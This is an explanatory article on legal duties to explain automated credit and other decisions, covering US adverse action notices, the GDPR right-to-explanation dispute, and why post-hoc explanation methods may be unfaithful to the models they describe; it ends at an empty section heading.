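# Legal duties to explain automated decisions and the unreliable explanation methods that grew up around them

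## What it means to explain an automated decision

Lenders, employers and public bodies use computer models to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them, and in many places the law requires them to give those people some explanation of the result. In the United States, lenders have had to give applicants a statement of reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. In the European Union, the duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 privacy law, and more recently from the AI Act. The field of explainable AI develops software meant to provide such explanations for models too complicated to read, but researchers dispute how accurately that software describes what the models do.

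Refused credit is the usual example, and it has led to fines. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the Hamburg data protection commissioner's interim summary of the year's fines, reports a €492,000 fine against a finance company, announced in September 2025. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit records, with no person involved, and the company did not answer adequately when they asked why. *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024) reports that Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for refusing one customer a comprehensible answer to the same question.

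A customer whose application was refused by a bank's software may want to know why, so that she can check whether the grounds make sense. She may want to contest the decision, which requires pointing to a possible mistake, such as a stranger's unpaid debt on her file. Or she may accept the refusal and want to know what to change before she applies again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out these three aims and argued that a bank could serve all of them without explaining the internal logic of its software.

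Different aims of explanation require different information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contestability, a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed, from recourse, meaning what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time. If the bank tells the applicant that €5,000 more income would have secured the loan, she can plan around that, but she still does not know whether a wrongly recorded default raised the income she needed. Huang and Grote argue that such statements are poor tools for finding errors in data or computation. They also distinguish both aims from justification, which concerns whether the bank should use the model at all. Answering that question takes test data and statistical training, so they assign it to developers and the institutions that use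 the model, whereas an applicant who contests a decision has to find the error herself.

### Models and the ways of explaining them

In this setting, a model is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a person and returns a number or a verdict, such as the probability that she will fail to repay a loan. The facts, such as her income, the age of her oldest account and the number of late payments, are called features. An algorithm produces the function through training, rather than a person writing it by hand. The algorithm works through past cases whose outcomes the lender knows and adjusts the function until its outputs fit those outcomes reasonably well. The lender then picks a cut-off and refuses applicants on the wrong side of it.

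An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read directly, such as a points scorecard, a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. Douglas (2025) points out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that with a decision tree for loans, one can trace every step from the applicant's income and credit history to the verdict, and then explain those steps to her. A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. According to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A legal duty of disclosure can remove the secrecy, but it does little to make a complicated model understandable. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a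 commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It is secret and draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well.

A developer's claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" needs proof like any other claim, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language software. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that researchers had treated as interpretable until later work cast doubt on those interpretations.

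For a black-box model the usual approach is a post-hoc explanation: a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards and leaves the model as it is. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all cases. A local explanation covers a single decision, and it is the kind a refused applicant receives. The common forms are these:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods, produce these, and a saliency map is the same thing for an image, drawn as a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered.
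- A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to imitate the complex one and then reads in its place.
- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the inputs would have to differ for the decision to change. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000.

American lenders had their own form of explanation long before this software existed. When they refuse credit or worsen its terms, they must send a statement of reasons called an adverse action notice. It usually consists of a few reason codes, which are short standard phrases for the factors that lowered the score.

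These explanations all describe how the model works, which is different from how the world works. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a disease caused by smoking. If the training data include age and blood pressure but not smoking, an explanation method may attribute the model's prediction to age. That could be a correct description of the model, but it would be wrong as an account of what causes the disease.

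### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a bank's model uses three features: the number of times an applicant has applied for credit in the past six months, the share of their card limits they have used, and the age of their oldest account. The bank refuses an applicant on a modest salary and writes that her income is too low for the amount she requested. Income cannot have been the reason for her score, because it is not an input to the model, even though the explanation seems plausible to her.

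The letter is plausible but not faithful. Plausibility is how well an explanation convinces a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They write that this may be the worst case if the explanation is unfaithful.

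The applicant looks up the income on her file, finds it correct, and concludes that the refusal was sound. She has no reason to check the card balances, which may contain an error. If she spends a year raising her income and applies again with everything else unchanged, the model will return the same score. Bordt and colleagues point out more generally that contesting a decision and seeking recourse both presuppose a true explanation.

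Rudin describes how a surrogate can mislead without anyone intending it, so nobody at the bank need have lied. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, race is correlated with both, so a surrogate that includes race could reproduce the model's predictions quite accurately. Anyone reading it would conclude that the model marks people down for being black, even though the model doesn't use race. Income could enter the bank's letter in the same way, because people who earn less may also use more of their card limits.

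An unfaithful explanation can also hide the real reason for a decision, which may suit the lender. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that Congress meant adverse action notices partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves will behave better. That works only if the notice is faithful. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone over a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason.

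### Why faithfulness is hard to check

The applicant has only one decision and one letter. She cannot run the model again with a different income to see whether the decision changes, and almost any plausible explanation would fit a single refusal. The bank may not know much more about how the model reached its decision. The EU AI Act calls a company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and a bank that uses the system the "deployer". The Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer, which may have bought the model from someone else.

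Conflicting incentives make the problem of unreliable explanations worse. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones, where the giver and the receiver of an explanation want different things. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting and have every reason to find out if an explanation is false. In an adversarial setting, a bank explaining a decision to a customer who may challenge it has a reason to prefer an explanation that she cannot challenge.

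Full access to the model would help less than one might expect. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even experts cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that testing whether explanations improve people's work does not show that the explanations are faithful. They imagine software that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the software reached its answers.

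Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. One test deletes the features named in the explanation to see whether the model's score drops, as it should if they mattered. Another keeps only those features to see whether the score stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and their credit example shows how easily a similar conflict arises. A model gives each applicant a risk score, where higher is worse. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The applicant has all four problems, and the bank's notice has room for two reasons.

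Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a formula that divides joint effects among the factors involved. Here it assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so the notice names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4 points, more than correcting either of the problems that the notice names. If that figure is a reporting error, the applicant has no prompt to look at it. The choice between two possible notices then depends on what one counts:

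| The notice names | Points that the formula assigns to the two reasons | Fall in the risk score if both are corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and heavy credit use | 5 | 7 |

Shanklin and colleagues show that the bank also cannot rely on ranking each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no blame to either.

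They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete instruction, because someone must first decide what to claim about the model, and should base that decision on the purpose of the notice. Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated function generally has no "true internal reason" for a given decision, even for an expert who can inspect everything. They ran four explanation methods on one person's result from one model, and the methods differed on which features had mattered most.

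Some explanations are still better than others. The letter about income fails on any reasonable reading, because the model does not have income as an input, so changing it can never change the output. Many explanations fall between that letter and a perfect account, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees and ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Rudin is stricter, arguing that if a tenth of a method's explanations are wrong, a reader who cannot tell which tenth has no good reason to trust any of them.

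### A claim in three parts

Critics connect these technical doubts to how the tools came into use. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by more than forty researchers, write that the GDPR made explainable AI "a compliance necessity" for companies and shaped academic research worldwide, but that the explanations are often unfaithful. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had earlier warned of a "transparency fallacy", which Bordt and colleagues take to mean that explanation duties could turn into box-ticking. Together, these critics argue that legal duties drove demand for unfaithful explanation tools, and that organisations met the duties on paper while the people affected understood no more than before.

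Any one of these claims could be true without the others. The claim about demand needs evidence that companies and researchers would have done less without the law. The dates alone are not enough, because DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its own explainable AI programme in 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR, and engineers wanted such tools for debugging anyway. Whether the tools were unfaithful depends on the tool, the model and the test.

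A bank can comply on paper without any software. In a report on refused loans, the German consumer federation vzbv (2025) described rejection letters in which banks use stock phrases to list criteria that might play a role, without saying which one decided the case. Every sentence in such a letter can be true, but the letter doesn't describe what the model did with this applicant, so its faithfulness to the model can't be tested.

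## Reasons for refused credit in the United States, 1970–2015

An American lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually used. Rejection letters like those the German consumer federation described would not meet this requirement. Congress started with a much weaker rule and took six years to reach this one.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 dealt with credit bureaus, the companies that keep files on people's borrowing and sell reports to lenders. A lender that refused someone credit wholly or partly because of such a report had to tell her so and give her the bureau's name and address. *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, explains that the purpose was to let her ask the bureau what was in her file. The lender did not have to tell her what in the report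 had counted against her.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned credit discrimination based only on sex and marital status. Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, which issued Regulation B in October 1975. That first version already required lenders to state reasons when they refused credit or closed an account. When the Board revised the regulation the next year, it changed the title of its form for stating reasons but not the text, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976).

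Congress wrote the duty into the Act itself in March 1976. The House approved the final text by 384 votes to 3 (Voteview, *94th Congress > House > Vote 677*). The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* also prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and against people living on public assistance. A lender now had 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refused credit, closed an existing account or worsened the account's terms, it had to send her a statement of "specific reasons" or tell her she could ask for one. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications a year could give their reasons orally. An applicant could sue for her losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

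In *Jochum v. Pico Credit Corporation of Westbank, Inc* (1984), the Fifth Circuit held that applicants who were refused credit could sue over a missing statement of reasons without alleging discrimination. A couple had applied for a loan to improve their home, and the lender refused after discovering earlier court judgments against them. By then the builders had finished the work. The couple said that nobody at the lender had ever told them why they were refused.

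The Senate committee behind the amendments expected the notices to discourage discrimination and to help refused applicants learn where their credit was weak and correct any wrong information the lender had relied on. Its examples of useful reasons were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt.

### What counts as a reason

The revised Regulation B, which took effect in March 1977, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit, and an official commentary explains how to do so. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules until July 2011, when Congress transferred the task to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) sets out.

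The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the current version of the commentary, requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must be faithful even when they seem implausible. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must write "age of automobile", although she may not see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender must disclose every principal reason. If it refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

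The commentary is much less strict about detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This is less than the Senate committee had in mind, since an applicant could learn what was wrong from each of its examples.

The Board also supplied a sample form, which in the mid-1980s had a checklist of 19 reasons, such as "insufficient income", "length of employment" and "delinquent credit obligations", and a line for anything else. Lenders had good reason to use the form's phrases, because a lender that completed it properly had complied with the law. In 1983 the Board warned that ticking the closest reason was improper if the lender had scored something else, so some lenders had evidently been doing this. A lender that considered only bank references, for example, had to write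 "insufficient bank references" rather than use the form's "insufficient credit references".

Courts disagreed about how specific a stated reason had to be. In 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old in New Orleans, asked the finance company GMAC to lend him $12,000 towards a BMW. GMAC refused him with a form letter that gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". The credit supervisor had in fact decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. The credit report GMAC used also mistakenly listed one of his two current jobs as a past one and a Sears account in good standing as a mere inquiry. But GMAC had marked the part of the letter about outside information "disclosure inapplicable", so nothing in the letter prompted him to check the report. The Fifth Circuit found the stated reason misleading, or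 at best excessively vague.

In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), a federal district court in Missouri reached the opposite conclusion. Sara Higgins had applied for a store card, and the company wrote that her score was too low, mainly because of "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". She had to work out for herself that the second reason meant she had a savings account but no checking account, and the third that she had no major bank card or petrol card. The judge called it a close question but ruled for the store, because the Board's rules did not require lenders to explain how or why a factor mattered. He wrote that without those rules he would probably have found a violation.

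### From a score to its reasons

A loan officer's stated reasons are hard to check because there is no exact record of how much each factor influenced her decision. A points scorecard does provide such a record, because the lender gives the applicant points for each answer, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The Federal Reserve's 1976 proposal described the points as weights based on a lender's past experience with applicants.

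The lender needs only the total to make its decision, but writing the notice requires breaking that total down by factor. The commentary names two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Under both methods, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

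Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 70, and an applicant scores 50:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, applicants who just passed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job tenure | 10 | 30 | 20 | 28 | 18 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 3 | 24 | −1 |
| Total | 50 | 98 | 48 | 72 | 22 |

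Her largest gap relative to all applicants is 25 points for missed payments, followed by 20 for job tenure and 3 for length of history. A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and then job tenure. Software can produce this simple feature attribution automatically by sorting the gaps and printing the reason codes for the largest ones, here "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of employment".

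The reasons are faithful because the score is a sum. The average total is the sum of the averages for each factor, so the applicant's 48-point shortfall is exactly the sum of her gaps on individual factors, 25 + 20 + 3. This is true even if people with short job tenure also tend to miss payments. Each gap is also the number of points she would have gained by earning the average for that factor, whatever her other answers were. For job tenure, that is 20 points. A shortfall cannot be divided this way in a model with joint penalties, like the one in Shanklin and colleagues' example.

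Even with a scorecard, the reasons depend on which group the lender compares the applicant with. When she is compared with applicants who only just passed, the largest gap is 18, for job tenure, followed by 5 for missed payments, and her credit history is slightly better than average. Both sets of gaps describe the same score correctly, and the commentary accepts either. If a scorecard has a dozen factors and the notice has room for four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine which factors the applicant is told about.

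Many lenders also buy a score from a credit bureau. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as amended, a lender that bases a refusal on such a score must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The Act requires these factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score (CFPB, 2024). They explain the bureau's score, but the lender may have refused for another reason, such as the applicant's income. Under the commentary, a lender that discloses them must therefore still give its own reasons. Regulators later applied the same standard to lenders that use complex algorithms.

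### What a faithful notice left out

The notice in the example doesn't include any points or the pass mark. The applicant was 20 points short. Average points for job tenure alone would have been just enough for her to pass, and average points for missed payments alone would have put her 5 points over. She can't learn from her two reasons that either improvement would have been enough, or how many more years in her job the lender would want to see.

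The notice also does not explain why each answer earns the points it does. An average applicant gets 40 points for her payment record and 30 for job tenure, presumably because of how earlier borrowers with similar answers repaid. She cannot tell from the phrase "length of employment" whether the lender's sample was large enough or whether the pattern still holds. The notice can be accurate even if a better scorecard would have qualified her for the loan.

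This matters most for preventing discrimination, the Senate committee's first aim. A notice may help expose a lender that gives a false reason. Someone who has held the same job for fifteen years and reads "length of employment" has reason to question it. A notice helps much less when the stated reason is true. In its 1976 proposal, the Board read the amended Act as covering some neutral-looking factors that lead lenders to refuse a protected group at a substantially higher rate, unless those factors have a manifest relationship to creditworthiness. Suppose women lose more points than men for job tenure. Each woman's notice would be accurate, but she couldn't discover the pattern without seeing many other applicants' results.

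Congress and the Federal Reserve Board directly regulated how scorecards used age. A lender could use age in a scoring system only if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound", and the lender could not give an applicant aged 62 or over fewer points for age than the best-scoring younger group. The Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977) describes the technical standards for developing and validating such systems. Congress also made clear that the Act did not stop people from obtaining a lender's credit standards through the usual procedures of a court or agency. An applicant who wanted to see the points would probably have had to sue.

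### Whether the notices helped

There is little evidence that notices did what Congress hoped. The Board's report covers 1976, before the amended duty took effect, and is mainly about whether lenders followed the original rules. Most violations examiners found were technical, and the Board blamed them on oversight or misunderstanding. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforced the Act against retailers and finance companies, received about 2,060 consumer complaints in the first eleven months of the year. These findings do not show whether applicants understood or could use the reasons they were given.

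The court cases reveal more about individual notices. Higgins wrote back to dispute the claim that she had paid late, and the judge took her letters as a sign that this reason had given her something to investigate. The store answered both letters with the same form letter, which added little. Fischl got more specific reasons only by telephoning GMAC. The Fifth Circuit quoted a 1980 law review article reporting that rejected applicants had severely criticised the phrase "insufficient credit references" because it did not tell them how to meet the lender's requirements. In 1979 the retailer Montgomery Ward had consented to a court order, obtained by the Justice Department, that stopped it from using the phrase without further detail.

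William Lund, who ran Maine's consumer credit regulator, thought scoring had made matters worse, even though lenders had been sending notices throughout. In *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, he wrote of a "re-mystification" of credit reporting, at a time when car insurers as well as lenders had begun to rely on scores. This is one official's judgement, but his office dealt with consumers.

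Court and regulatory cases cannot show how often notices worked, because an applicant who reads her notice, finds an error and has it corrected has no reason to sue. The effect of notices on discrimination is even harder to isolate, because the Act's ban on racial discrimination and the amended duty to give reasons both took effect on 23 March 1977.

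## The dispute over a right to explanation in the GDPR, 1995–2018

In Europe, the duty to explain automated decisions came from privacy law rather than credit law. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 let people see the data that companies and public bodies held about them and demand corrections. Article 12 added a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing, at least when a computer alone made a significant decision about someone. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions. The only safeguard it named was a chance for people to give their point of view.

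A directive takes effect through national laws, so member states had to interpret "logic involved" for themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), found that French and British law required companies to name the factors they had considered but let them keep the weights secret. German law went further and let someone who received an unfavourable automated decision ask for the main reasons, much as a refused loan applicant could in the United States.

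This did little for people who wanted to understand their credit scores. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the credit bureau Schufa could keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights and the groups of people it used for comparison. The court also found that no automated decision had taken place, because the score only helped prepare a decision that a human made. Wachter and colleagues saw a loophole, because if even nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the rules, a lender can avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Courts across Europe did little else to clarify the right in more than twenty years.

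### What the GDPR provides

The European Parliament adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it replaced the Directive in May 2018. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. These are the parts that bear on explanations:

| Part of the GDPR | What the person should get | When | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice that automated decision-making exists, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences for her | When the company collects her data, or within about a month if the data come from someone else | Yes |
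| Article 15 | The same information | Whenever she asks | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | Human intervention, and a chance to express her view and contest the decision | After the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | The Article 22(3) safeguards, "specific information" and an explanation of the decision | After the decision | No |

Article 22 covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions about a person if a contract with them requires it, a law authorises it or they explicitly consent.

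In the GDPR, a right to an explanation appears by name only in Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but the European Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital cannot itself be a legal rule.

The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR did not include a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In 2013 the Parliament proposed adding one to the article that became Article 22, and also wanted that article to cover decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. In 2014 the Council, which represents national governments, suggested putting the explanation in the recital instead, and the final text followed the Council.

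The move made the phrase ambiguous. Under the Parliament's draft, a human would assess the case, and the person affected would then get an explanation of "the decision reached after such assessment", meaning the result of the human review. Recital 71 repeats those words but mentions only human "intervention", so a reader can take "such assessment" to mean the computer's assessment.

### Two papers from Oxford

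In a short paper for a machine-learning workshop, *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would let users ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Their legal argument took up about a paragraph and rested on a GDPR recital, with the word "algorithmic" inserted before "assessment", although elsewhere in the paper they noted that recitals are not law. As the binding provision, they reprinted an Article 11 addressed to member states, which is not the adopted GDPR's article on automated decisions. They later dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14, as Selbst and Powles pointed out in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017).

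Goodman and Flaxman wrote that an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people could find out which features matter most or whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. They considered neural networks perhaps the hardest case. They saw promise in research on algorithms that measure each input's influence using only black-box access to a trained model, which is a form of feature attribution. Researchers at the workshop heard about both the new right and a possible technical way to satisfy it in the same paper.

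Wachter and colleagues replied that no such right existed. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of specific decisions. For a credit scoring system, a general explanation would cover the types of data it uses and what lenders do with the scores. A specific explanation would tell one person how the system arrived at her score, including how much each factor weighed. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Only a general explanation is possible before a decision, because there is no result yet to explain.

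Most people took a right to explanation to mean a right to the reasons for a specific decision after it was made. Wachter and colleagues could not find this right in any binding article. Article 22(3) lists safeguards but does not include it. They took the drafting history to show that legislators had omitted it deliberately, and added that fining companies for breaching a duty that no article clearly sets out would conflict with the rule of law. Articles 13 and 14 could not contain the right either, because they require companies to give notice before making any decision.

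Article 15 was harder to reconcile with their argument, because a person can ask for the information at any time, including after a refusal. They argued that it uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14 and should mean the same thing. The phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and the German version refers to intended consequences. They also cited German law under the Directive, which had granted separate rights to know the main reasons and the logic. Legislators would not have needed both if knowing the logic already included knowing the reasons.

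Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR grants only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general, and that trade secrets could limit it further. They thought courts might still establish a right to reasons, either by deciding that people need reasons to contest a decision or by reading the right into Article 15. They called the second route plausible but unlikely. In 2025 the Court of Justice relied on Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling that arguably confirmed a right to explanation, according to Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026).

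### The case for a right

Selbst and Powles thought both papers had neglected the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Directive had given people a right only to knowledge of the logic. They argued that the information now had to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed judging it by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she should be able to exercise her rights, for example by working out whether she has grounds for a discrimination claim. They did not want a rigid rule, like the one in American law, requiring the principal factors behind each decision, because it might rule out neural networks that a company could usefully explain in another way.

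They also attacked both of Wachter and colleagues' distinctions. Once a developer has trained a model, the same inputs generally produce the same output, so anyone with a complete explanation of the system can work out any particular decision. If a bank publishes its scorecard, with the points for every answer and the pass mark, an applicant can add up her own score and see where she would lose points, even before she applies. The general explanation then also explains her specific decision, whether she gets it before or after the bank decides.

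This argument is weaker for a black-box model. Suppose the bank's model consists of hundreds of decision trees. The bank could publish all of them, and the applicant's result would follow from them, but neither she nor the bank's staff could work out the reasons from them. Someone would have to write a summary, and a summary that is right about the model in general can be wrong about her. Selbst and Powles acknowledged this problem, writing that the average importance of each feature explains a good deal to a typical person and nothing to an outlier. They argued that because each person holds the right individually, the information has to be meaningful to that person. They accepted that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, companies cannot lawfully use it.

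On their reading, a bank with a complicated model would have to replace it with a simpler one or find a way to explain individual results. Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring only a general description of the system. Under that reading, companies have much less reason to buy explanation software.

The two sides were closer than their titles suggest, since both accepted that people are entitled to some account of how a system works. Selbst and Powles objected that Wachter and colleagues called this a "right to be informed" and published it under a title denying any right to explanation. They expected the first company in court to cite that title. They also pointed out that Wachter and colleagues dismissed Recital 71 as non-binding but relied on other recitals to protect trade secrets. They replied that one rejected proposal in the drafting history proves little, because negotiators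 made and rejected many. The rejection is still good evidence that Article 22 was not meant to contain the right, but the proposal did not concern Article 15, whose wording is more open.

Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), also found a right in the GDPR, which they called legibility. They thought the problem with these algorithms was that the people affected could not read them. With machine learning, they added, even the company using the algorithm may not understand it and so have no explanation to pass on. Moerel and Storm, in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018), also agreed with those who found a right to explanation by reading the provisions in context, but thought everyone had overlooked the GDPR's accountability requirement, which applies to companies whether or not anyone asks for an explanation.

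### The transparency fallacy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help people much even if it existed. They argued that transparency is only the beginning of accountability, because someone must also question the company and make it face consequences. They feared that lawmakers and researchers would put their effort into a kind of transparency that might not be feasible or match what people need, and that it would then become as meaningless as the consent people give to privacy policies. They called this the "transparency fallacy". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they described it as an illusion of remedy and added that individual privacy rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person.

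Individual rights are also poorly suited to some of the harms, because algorithms often cause harm through how they classify groups, while data protection law gives remedies to one person at a time. As with the American notices, an accurate explanation of why one woman was refused cannot show whether the model refuses women more often than men.

On technical grounds, Edwards and Veale doubted that what explanation software produces matches the "logic" the law refers to. They distinguished global, or "model-centric", explanations from "subject-centric" ones, which describe the part of the model around one person's case. Subject-centric explanations seemed more useful to someone seeking a remedy, but they may reveal little about the logic of the system as a whole. They can also be poorer when a decision depends on a great many factors, and how well they work depends on who is asking.

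They were more hopeful about surrogates, which they called pedagogical explanations, because these might let a company explain its system without revealing trade secrets. But the applicant would have no way of knowing how closely the surrogate matched the original system.

Edwards and Veale remarked in passing that computer scientists had developed their explanation methods "partially in response" to the law. The remark is early evidence that the law influenced research, but it does not show how large the influence was. Some of the work was older than the GDPR, including a method published in 2014 that appears in Selbst and Powles's list of explanation research.

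As alternatives, Edwards and Veale pointed to the GDPR's provisions on impact assessments and certification. They also wanted regulators and civil society groups to be able to examine whole systems for accuracy and bias, so that the people those systems had refused would not have to do this themselves.

### What the authorities asked of companies

The Article 29 Working Party, a joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. It read Article 22 as a general prohibition on solely automated decisions with significant effects. Under this reading, a company needs one of the listed exceptions before it makes such a decision. Others read the article as a right that a person has to invoke. In *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, Thouvenin, Früh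 and Henseler (2022) found scholars still divided over this question four years after the law took effect.

The authorities also tried to narrow the loophole for decisions involving a human. According to the October 2017 draft, which Selbst and Powles quote, a token gesture would not count as human involvement. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the available input and output data.

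The draft listed what companies would usually have to tell people: the categories of data they used and where the data came from, how they built any profile and what statistics they used to build it, why the profile was relevant, and how they used it in the decision. The authorities considered this generally more useful than a complex mathematical explanation, though companies should also provide one if experts needed it to check the process.

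The draft gave some support to both sides of the main academic dispute. The authorities wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis", which supports Selbst and Powles. But they also said that Article 15 implies general oversight rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had argued.

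The guidelines did not tell companies which explanation method to use or how to check that an explanation matched the model. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes their recommendation of "algorithmic auditing", which means testing that systems perform as intended and do not produce erroneous, discriminatory or unjustified results. A company whose decisions passed such an audit could still give unfaithful explanations. A European bank could cover much of the authorities' list with a true but general description of its system, and the guidelines set no test of faithfulness for any software it used to explain individual refusals. American lenders, by contrast, had an explicit standard of accuracy for their reasons.

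### Why counterfactuals appealed to lawyers

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt returned to the problem later in 2017 in a paper with Chris Russell that proposed counterfactual explanations. They listed four barriers to explaining how automated systems work internally. First, the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. Second, any such right would cover only solely automated decisions with significant effects. Third, complex models were hard to explain. Fourth, companies had an interest in keeping their models secret, to protect trade secrets and to stop applicants from gaming the system.

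Counterfactuals avoid much of the technical difficulty of explaining a model and reveal very little of it. To tell a refused applicant what income would have secured the loan, the bank only has to run its model on altered inputs. She learns one combination of inputs that the model would accept but none of its weights, and she does not need to understand how it works. Unlike a surrogate, a counterfactual describes the bank's own model, so an auditor could check it by entering the higher income.

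A counterfactual explains a specific decision after the fact, so the proposal offered people more than Wachter and Mittelstadt believed the GDPR required, but it did not necessarily meet Selbst and Powles's minimum. An applicant who is told what income she needed does not learn whether the model also penalized her for a factor correlated with her sex or ethnic origin, so she may still not know whether she has a discrimination claim.

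## How the explanation methods of 2013–2017 work

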